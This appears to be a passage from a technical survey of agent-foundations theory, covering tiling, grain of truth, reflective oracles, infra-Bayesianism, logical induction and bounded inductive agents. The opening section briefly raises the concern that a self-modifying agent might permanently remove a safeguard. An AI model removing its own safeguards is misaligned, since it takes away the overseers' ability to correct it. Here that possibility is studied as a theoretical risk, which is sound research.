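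3. If the later action is the one from the best combination, the agent expects at least the value of that combination.
4. The agent is certain that its ordinary decision rule will select this later action.
5. The agent knows that it will follow its ordinary rule. So its best action without self-modification is worth at least as much as forcing the later action.

The agent does not need to know what it will do later, which satisfies the Vingean Principle, but it does need to know how well it will do. Demski and colleagues compare the third step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they consider the assumption almost a violation of the principle. They also limit each self-modification to one later action, which can't itself be a self-modification. The conclusion is also modest, because an agent that does not strictly prefer to remove a safeguard may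 still be indifferent between removing and keeping it.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third step. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best combination by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, self-modification can look better by at most ε, because no later step increases the error. The manuscript then argues that, under further assumptions, the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. One of these assumptions is that the agent's actions in different situations are statistically independent, which the manuscript proposes to drop if the agent is required to explore.

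An average can tend to zero even if the agent still prefers, in rare cases, to modify itself, and a single permanent modification could remove a safeguard. Learning may not correct this kind of mistake. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences in a finite time.

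## Model classes that include the agent itself

An agent that learns from observation, as AIXI does, has only its hypothesis class, the set of world models it considers, whereas an agent that checks a successor by proof has the successor's code. The learning agent shifts weight towards the models that predict well, so it can find the true model only if that model was in the class from the start. If the world contains the agent, or other agents as capable as it is, the true model has to describe them too, and most hypothesis classes contain no such model.

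### Why the agent does not fit

Suppose an agent compares a thousand world models by running them all, and each takes up to a second. The comparison can take about a quarter of an hour. A model of a world that contains this agent has to compute what the agent does. If it repeats the agent's calculations, it also takes about a quarter of an hour, which is over the one-second limit, so it is not one of the thousand. Raising the limit to an hour doesn't help, because the agent then needs up to a thousand hours. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP that an agent that has to work with all its hypotheses is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space.

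A commenter under *Embedded World-Models* noted that in several ideal theories of reasoning, the reasoner can use more computation than the hypotheses or traders it evaluates. In Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses for prediction, the hypotheses are computable but the procedure that weighs them is not. In logical induction, the traders have to be fast, but the algorithm that sets prices against all of them may be slow.

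A quick model cannot get the agent's actions right without repeating its calculations. For example, suppose an agent predicts a series of bits using eight models, each of which gives a definite bit for every step. The agent discards any model that gives a wrong bit, and it predicts the bit that most of the surviving models give, or 0 if they are evenly split. The environment contains the agent's code, runs it to find the prediction, and outputs the other bit, so at least half of the surviving models are wrong at each step. At most four models survive the first step, two the second and one the third. None survives the fourth, so the environment was not among the eight.

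If a quick model could predict this agent, an equally quick model could predict it and output the opposite. That second model would be correct at every step, so it cannot have been one of the eight either. The designer can add it as a ninth, but an agent with nine models is a different program that makes different predictions, and the ninth model does not match the environment that outputs the opposite of those new predictions. A model that refers to the new agent instead never finishes running, because the agent runs the model, which runs the agent, and so on.

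AIXI escapes this opponent only because AIXI is not computable, so no computable environment can calculate what it will do. For the same reason, an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class excludes it.

### What a grain of truth provides

A hypothesis class has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment, including any other agents, a weight above zero. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993. Kosoy calls it "non-realisability" when no hypothesis describes the world exactly.

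The true model needs only a small weight in the agent's mixture for the agent to learn to predict well. If that weight is one in a thousand, the mixture gives every series of observations at least a thousandth of the probability that the true model gives it. If the agent kept predicting badly, the mixture's probability for the observations would eventually fall below a thousandth of the true model's, which is impossible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1962 theorem that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, even in a world that never settles down or repeats itself. The limit on the total error is proportional to the logarithm of 1/weight, so it only doubles if the weight is one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

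Without a grain of truth, an agent may never improve. Suppose it has two models of a coin, one in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time and one in which it lands heads 10% of the time, and starts by giving them equal weight. The environment shows whichever side the agent thinks is less likely, or heads if the agent thinks both are equally likely.

1. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the environment shows heads.
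2. The weights are now 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The environment shows tails.
3. One head and one tail are equally likely under both models, so the weights are equal again and the cycle restarts.

The coin alternates between heads and tails, but neither model can represent this. Even after a million tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of 82% before every toss that lands tails.

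Kalai and Lehrer proved that in a repeated game, if each player assigns some probability to the others' actual strategies and plays optimally given its own beliefs, the players eventually behave almost as in a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The hard part is finding a class of strategies that meets the condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player betrays, and then betrays forever. The class also includes a strategy that never betrays first. A player who expects the other to betray at step 10 does best to betray at step 9, which is another strategy in the class. The best reply is in the class whatever weights a player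 initially gives the strategies.

Once tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the class no longer contains every best reply. After both players have betrayed, a single act of cooperation can bring a tit-for-tat player back to cooperating, so a patient player who believes that it faces tit-for-tat will cooperate. No strategy in the enlarged class does so at that point. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding this reply as well starts a regress. The new strategy changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may be missing from the first player's class.

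The class therefore has to contain the best replies to itself from the outset. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a class containing only one Nash equilibrium meets this condition but leaves the players nothing to learn, and that the class of all strategies is so large that there is usually no useful way to spread weight over it.

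### Reflective oracles

The halting oracle that proof-based agents use is not enough here, because a machine with one can predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another machine with a halting oracle. The Löbian obstacle was a similar limitation, since each theory could prove the soundness only of weaker ones.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which may toss coins and always outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

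1. If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule covers programs that do the opposite of what the oracle's answers imply. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

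- If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the first rule makes the oracle answer yes every time. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the second rule makes the oracle answer no every time. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − x = 1/2. The third rule allows the oracle to answer at random, and it must answer yes exactly half the time.

The oracle still gives firm answers to other questions about M, such as yes for p = 0.4 and no for p = 0.6. Any program can therefore narrow down another program's probabilities by repeatedly querying the oracle at the midpoint of the remaining range.

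Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle follows these rules for all programs at once. They also gave a more concrete construction for a finite set of questions, which works if the programs make only a limited number of queries, all from that set. The construction turns the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria are consistent sets of answers.

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. Suppose that two actions have average values of 0.8 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can't safely find these values by simulating the world, which may contain another agent that is simulating it. Instead, it writes a program that gets the two values from the world program and outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. Without running this program, the agent asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes if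 the first action is better, no if the second is better, and either if they are equally good.

Suppose two such agents play the coin game in which the first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. If the first were more likely to show heads, tails would be better for the second, so the oracle would have the second show tails. But then the first would also do better with tails, which contradicts the assumption that it favors heads. Similar arguments show that the first can't favor tails and the second can't favor either side, so both players show each side half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, with any randomness coming from the oracle's answers. Each agent treats its opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, whereas classical game theory starts from a list of players.

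### Bayesian agents that can model their equals

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a hypothesis class for agents like AIXI. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. Some of these programs can run forever without producing an output, so their output probabilities can sum to less than 1, as in AIXI's mixture. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may set the probability of outputting 1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

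A program with the oracle can produce the weighted mixture of all these environments, so the mixture is itself an environment in the class. Such a program can also find a best action in the mixture by comparing actions as above. An environment that contains a second agent of the same design is therefore in the first agent's class, and each agent has a grain of truth about the other. The earlier argument about running time does not apply, because the oracle answers immediately, however long the program it is asked about would take to run.

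A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with the coin game. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round by always showing the opposite of the first player's coin. But each player's prior gives a very high probability to a world in which any departure from its routine means zero reward forever, so neither tests this belief and learns that it is false.

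The sampling rule avoids the trap because its random draws make the agent explore enough to learn its environment. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses this rule and draws a new environment from time to time, the probability that a given agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply tends to 1. The result holds for all computable games, including ones that never repeat, but not for situations the players never reach, because they have no chance to learn about those.

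Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, report that the earlier work had not fully formulated or proved the case Kalai and Lehrer had in mind. In that case, the players know the game and follow their beliefs without sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove it by constructing a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the class and is itself in the class. Players who use this mixture to predict one another come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

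Several earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. One, by John Nachbar, shows that no class can meet four conditions together. Roughly, these are that players learn to predict each other, that the class contains simple variations of its strategies, that each player has a nearly best reply in the class, and that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart whose moves it always makes with at least some fixed probability. The new class fails the last condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list and makes the opposite move. The list includes every deterministic strategy in the class, so each of them at some step makes a move that this strategy has zero probability of making at that step.

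Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, the players of the coin game are almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and has no room for arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can fill gaps in a way that makes the two sides exactly equal in value. This protects the theorem, but random play then depends on exact ties that the oracle provides.

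### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers. Their program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns rough answers to the first k questions and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check whether the answers contradict the rules for a reflective oracle. If they do, it tries other answers, and if none work, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has, so someone who stops the program early won't know how good the answer is.

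Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to any finite number of actions and obtain limit-computable strategies that converge to equilibrium. The ideal can therefore be approximated, but these results do not bound how long it takes for an approximation to become useful. Some other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable.

The second drawback is that the rules allow many different oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. This game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses a side at random with equal odds, in which case they collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a matching reflective oracle. All three equilibria therefore have consistent oracles, and the theory gives no basis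 for choosing among those oracles.

The drivers also need to use the same oracle. If one consults the "left" oracle and the other the "right" oracle, each expects a safe passage and they crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for agents in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept when an agent uses the oracle only to predict itself, since the predictor and the predicted are then the same agent.

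### One universe for agent and environment

In all of these designs, the agent's own policy stays outside its model. The model maps the agent's actions to observations, and its environment includes the other players but not the agent. Meulemans and colleagues remove this division in a framework they call MUPI. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the whole alternating sequence of actions and observations, so the agent predicts its own next action in the same way that it predicts its next observation.

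As a result, the agent's own action becomes evidence about which universe it is in. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs of 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray, and 0 for cooperating with a betrayer. The agent considers four universes. It gives most of the weight to those in which both players act the same way, because it thinks the other player is probably similar to itself.

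| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 |
| Both betray | 0.45 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.05 |

If the agent cooperates, it is in the first or third universe, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If the agent betrays, the other player cooperates with probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The agent cooperates because that has the higher expected payoff.

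An agent that does not count its own action as evidence keeps the probability of the other player's cooperation at 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 whether it cooperates or betrays. It expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from betraying, so it betrays. This is the dispute between evidential decision theory, which counts an action as evidence about the world, and causal decision theory, which considers only the action's effects. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule, partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

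Meulemans and colleagues use a version of AIXI's prior that gives shorter programs more weight, which favours universes with similar agents. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes only a few more, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. They report a proof that, under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

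Their convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, which now means that the class contains the true universe, agent included. Under this assumption, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of others. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Observations correct an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but its beliefs about the actions it avoids can stay wrong. The agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

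To meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to universes. They also report proving that the reflective universal inductor, an alternative predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult, exists. Joint AIXI, a related design by Wyeth and Hutter, also predicts actions and observations together, but its class has neither an oracle nor an inductor of this kind. The agent lies outside its own class and fails to learn certain adversarial sequences.

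The framework also assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a probability above zero. Without it, the 0/0 problem returns for actions that the agent is certain not to take. Including one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this assumption, but the resulting estimates can still be as bad as those of Demski and Garrabrant's agent with the cosmic ray.

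### Partial models

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, does not require a model to describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might restrict the probability of a yes-or-no event only to between 0.3 and 0.45. The sets are convex, which means that every weighted average of two distributions in a set is also in the set.

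Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that meet this condition, so it leaves the odd-numbered bits completely open. They could even come from an uncomputable process. Her interviewer asked why an ordinary Bayesian could not average over the set. She replied that the average is itself a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis was supposed to leave open.

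An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the distributions in the set. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or sit out. The even-numbered bits are 0. On odd-numbered steps, the environment outputs the bit the agent thinks less likely, or 1 if the agent favors neither.

The first example is an ordinary Bayesian that knows about the even-numbered bits and uses the two coin models for the odd-numbered ones, with heads as 1. In 100 steps it wins all 50 even bets. On the odd steps it alternates, as before, between no preference and being 82% sure of 1. It sits out the 25 steps where it has no preference and loses the other 25, so it ends with 25.

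The infra-Bayesian agent has only the partial model. It bets on the even-numbered bits, because those bets win under every distribution in the set, and declines to bet on the odd-numbered bits, because those bets lose in the worst case. It ends with 50 whatever process produces the odd-numbered bits. The agent could have known this in advance, since the guarantee requires only that the partial model be true.

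The same example shows the downside of caution. Because the agent never has a preference about the odd-numbered bits, the environment always sets them to 1, and the agent sees 50 ones in a row without betting on any of them. Here, betting would have caused the environment to output bits that went against the agent's preference. But if the odd-numbered bits were 1 for some harmless reason, the agent would have given up a gain of 50 unnecessarily.

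Other hypotheses can make the agent bolder. The agent can weight several sets, take the worst case within each, and average the results. Suppose a second hypothesis, with weight w, says that every odd-numbered bit is 1. A bet on 1 is then worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1, so the agent bets only if w is above one half. A Bayesian who replaced the open bits with fair coin tosses would value the same bet at w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w and would make it for any positive w.

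Partial models weaken the grain-of-truth condition but do not remove it, because the true world still has to lie in one of the sets. A designer can ensure this by including the set of all distributions, but every bet loses in the worst case over that set, so the hypothesis gives no reason to bet on anything. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the regularities the designer specifies.

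Kosoy says that the theory also handles a large class of problems in which something predicts the agent, because such an environment can never be one of the agent's full models. One example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950 on average. An agent that decides after seeing heads refuses, because it can no longer gain anything by paying.

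Updating on observations is difficult for infra-Bayesian agents in general. If an agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it correctly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced convex sets of distributions with more general mathematical objects that allow consistent updates. An agent that keeps the convex sets can instead fix its whole policy before the first observation, but then it has to search the much larger space of policies.

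## Agents that reason without a stated model of the world

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of the world undescribed, but like AIXI it starts from a class of world models. Other designs start from something else, such as betting strategies, pieces of advice, or forecasts of the agent's own reward. The oldest grew out of the problem of logical uncertainty, which an agent faces when it knows how a machine works but can't calculate what the machine will do.

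### A distribution over complete theories

In principle, an agent can handle logical uncertainty with explicit models. It lists the possibilities and gives each one a weight, as the traveller did with the open and the closed bridge. Each possibility is a complete theory, a consistent set of sentences that includes either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of the language. Every complete theory has a model, by the completeness theorem. So a distribution over complete theories is also a distribution over models, except that it doesn't distinguish models in which the same sentences are true.

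The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that probabilities for sentences come from such a distribution exactly when they are coherent, which means they meet three conditions. Every sentence provable from the axioms must have probability 1. Every sentence whose negation is provable must have probability 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

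In 2012 Demski proposed a way to generate coherent probabilities by building a theory at random. The procedure draws sentences one after another, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the finished theory.

Suppose the only axiom is "A or B", and the procedure draws from A, not-A, B and not-B with equal odds. If it draws not-A first, it will later reject not-B, so it ends with not-A and B. If it draws A first, it keeps whichever of B and not-B comes up next. Adding up the cases gives three complete theories:

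| Complete theory | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 |
| A and not-B | 3/8 |
| not-A and B | 3/8 |

A is therefore true with probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8.

For arithmetic, no program can carry out this procedure, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A cleverer method would not help, since no program can compute any coherent probabilities that give Peano arithmetic's axioms probability 1:

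1. Suppose that a program could compute them to any precision. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping either the sentence or its negation each time.
2. The sentences kept so far have a positive probability together. It is the sum of their probability with the new sentence and their probability with its negation, so at least one of these two is positive.
3. Compute both more and more precisely until one is clearly above zero, and keep that option.
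4. The result is a computable, consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and settles every sentence. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that there is no such theory.

A program can still approach Demski's probabilities by treating a set of sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction, then correcting its estimates. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say that his algorithm becomes coherent in the limit, but they consider this standard too weak because they want sensible probabilities long before a program finishes running. A reasoner can meet the standard while being 100% sure that a program will output 0 and 100% sure that it will output 1, as long as it corrects itself once the program has finished.

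### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For every sentence there is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for each share and must buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it may have output everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

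Let S be the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even". Suppose a share in S costs $0.50 and a share in not-S costs $0.30. A trader who buys one of each pays $0.80.

| | If S is true | If S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Share in S | 1.00 | 0 |
| Share in not-S | 0 | 1.00 |
| Price paid | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Profit | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The trader earns $0.20 either way, without knowing anything about π. Nobody has to find the digit, and the same trade works for a sentence that the axioms leave undecided.

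Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before the truth is known by considering every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its total losses by any day, in any of that day's worlds, never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

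A single profit of $0.20 is not exploitation. But if the pair cost $0.80 every day, the trader would make $200 in 1,000 days without risking anything, and its profits would keep growing. A logical inductor can therefore make this mistake occasionally, but it must eventually stop.

The older argument for probability theory requires that a rational person's betting odds never allow anyone to make a sure profit. Only someone who knows every theorem meets this standard, because anyone who knows a theorem that the person doesn't can make a sure profit by betting on it. Logical induction meets a weaker standard, protecting the reasoner only from unlimited losses to efficient strategies.

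### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices, which could create a paradox. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. Traders then profit by buying it below $0.50, when it is true, and by selling it at $0.50 or above, when it is false. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 wants to trade at every price.

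Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. The trader in the last example could set the number of pairs it buys to 1 minus the price of a pair in dollars. At $0.80 it would buy 0.2 of a pair and earn $0.04, and at $1 it would stop trading.

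Each day the algorithm simulates a larger set of traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm publishes prices close enough to these that the large trader never exploits the market. No efficient trader can exploit it either, because the large trader would profit without limit if any of them could.

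### Incoherent prices with a coherent limit

On any particular day, the prices need not come from a distribution over models. Exactly one of S and not-S is true in every model, so any distribution would make their probabilities add up to 1, unlike the prices of the pair at $0.80. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 0.12, while the price of ψ alone is 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, since one bad day allows only a limited profit.

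In the limit, the prices come from a distribution over complete theories. Each price must settle, because if it kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least $0.20 each time. The settled prices must also pass Gaifman's test, because any lasting violation would allow a trade like the one with S and not-S. The logical inductor therefore approaches the kind of explicit distribution that no program can compute, although it never lists the theories.

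The main attraction of a logical inductor is its behavior before the limit. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. The proof source can confirm the claim for input n only after the run finishes. The logical inductor learns the pattern and, on day n, gives the claim about input n a probability close to 1. Its probabilities for the three outputs also come to add up to about 1, even if it can't tell which output is right. If no efficient method predicts remote digits of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

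The limiting distribution includes nonstandard models. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a sentence can't fall to zero unless the axioms refute it. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for at most $1, and in some world the axioms allow, every share would be worth $1.

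"Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is such a sentence, so the logical inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But for every computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols tends to 1 as n grows.

Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, and no exceptions, should approach certainty that the claim is always true. In arithmetic, this would rule out models in which the only exceptions are nonstandard numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues drop the condition because no computable procedure can meet it and also have a coherent limit.

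### Self-knowledge and self-trust

Sentences of arithmetic can describe what a program will do, so they can describe the logical inductor's own prices. The inductor learns to price these sentences accurately. If its price for a sentence on day n is clearly above 0.7, the probability it assigns to that price being above 0.7 approaches 1 as n grows, and if the price is clearly below 0.7, that probability approaches 0. These results apply to sequences of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can generate.

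This still works for paradoxical sentences, such as "my price on day n is below $0.80" for each n. The price of the nth sentence on day n converges to $0.80 as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of $0.80 the next one will fall on. Traders would buy if the sentences seemed true more than 80% of the time and sell if they seemed true less often.

The logical inductor also comes to trust its future prices. Its current price for a sentence approaches its expectation of the later price, so it doesn't keep considering a claim unlikely while expecting to consider it likely tomorrow. Roughly, the probability it now gives a claim, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability above 95%, is at least 95%.

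This trust has a deliberate exception. For example, a sentence might state that its own price tomorrow will be below $0.50. If tomorrow's price is exactly $0.50, the sentence is false, so the logical inductor gives it a probability near 0 conditional on that price. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to $0.50, the inductor gives it a probability of roughly 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still recognise a case in which that later self must be wrong.

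Löb's theorem prevented an agent from trusting its own future proofs, so approximate trust is a gain. But these results only describe what happens eventually. They don't limit how many days the logical inductor needs before its errors become small, and the day-23 example shows that they guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also isn't a decision procedure, and it doesn't choose which sentences to reason about.

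### From beliefs to choices

An agent could use a logical inductor's prices to calculate the expected payoff of each action and take the best one. This runs into a long-standing problem with counterfactuals, because an agent that never takes an action never sees a payoff that could correct its beliefs about that action. Occasional random actions would provide the evidence. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise.

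Their example of a problem such a theory must handle has two options. Option 0 is always worth 1/2. Option 1 is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know which option it was going to choose, and would then want the other one, because the other would be worth more. So no deterministic agent with complete knowledge can always choose the better option.

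Oesterheld and colleagues replace traders with hypotheses that give advice. In each of an endless series of decision problems, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and states its own estimate of the reward. It learns the reward only for the option it takes, and the theory doesn't define what the other options would have paid. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

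1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. It must follow the advice again and again, and in these tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis recommends option 0 and promises a reward of 1/2. This promise always holds, so no evidence against the hypothesis can build up, and the agent's estimate can be below 1/2 only finitely often. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then receive at least 1/2 on average. Option 1 gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose option 0 almost all the time.

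Another hypothesis recommends option 1 and promises 1. The agent has to test it forever, but the tests can become rare. If it tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 11 tests in the first 1,024 rounds. Over those tests, the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total of 11. If the agent always estimates 1/2, it overestimates by a total of 5.5, or about 0.005 per round. The hypothesis's total shortfall grows without limit, while the agent's average overestimate per round shrinks to zero.

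The two conditions also deal with the 5-and-10 problem if an agent faces it repeatedly. With the payoffs scaled to 0.5 and 1, an agent that kept taking the $5 could not keep estimating more than 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts a payoff of 1 would then keep exceeding the agent's estimate, so the agent would have to test it, and every test would confirm the prediction. A false belief about the $10 therefore can't persist by keeping the agent from taking it, as a spurious proof does. Garrabrant's objection to random exploration still applies, however, since some actions can't be tested twice.

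Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by running an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.7 and brings in 0.5 loses 0.2. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance so that it gets further chances. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the amount given to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances do not distort the agent's estimates in the long run.

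A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, so, like the reasoners in the previous section, it falls outside its own hypothesis class. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra time is unavoidable in general. A BRIA can still handle worlds where something predicts its choices, because it judges hypotheses only by the rewards they deliver. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it learns to take one box.

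The results are less definite in games. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by betraying. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than 1. They can learn to cooperate every time, although each cares only about the present round, but this isn't guaranteed. They can also settle near a pattern in which both cooperate in one round out of ten and both betray in the rest, which gives each an average of 1.1 per round.

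### Predicting returns instead of environments

A BRIA considers only the reward of its present choice, while AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee propose, also considers future rewards. Most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free, meaning the program learns how good its actions are without learning how the world works. Before AIQI, all the agents that theorists had proved optimal in very general environments used world models, and it was an open problem whether a model-free agent could match them.

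AIQI predicts its own return, a weighted sum of the rewards over the next H steps in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, the return from step t is

(1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁).

If γ is 0.5 and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the return over three steps is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. AIQI rounds this down to a point on a scale, such as 0.6 on a scale of tenths. It has a class of return predictors, which each use the history and a possible next action to give probabilities for the rounded return. AIQI weighs them by how well they have predicted so far, as AIXI does with environments. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, without simulating the world or planning ahead. With a small probability τ, it instead picks an action at random.

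The agent learns the return from step t only after H steps, so AIQI divides the steps among N separate mixtures of predictors, where N is at least H. If N is 104, one mixture makes the predictions for steps 1, 105, 209 and so on. The agent already knows the return from one of these steps when it reaches the next.

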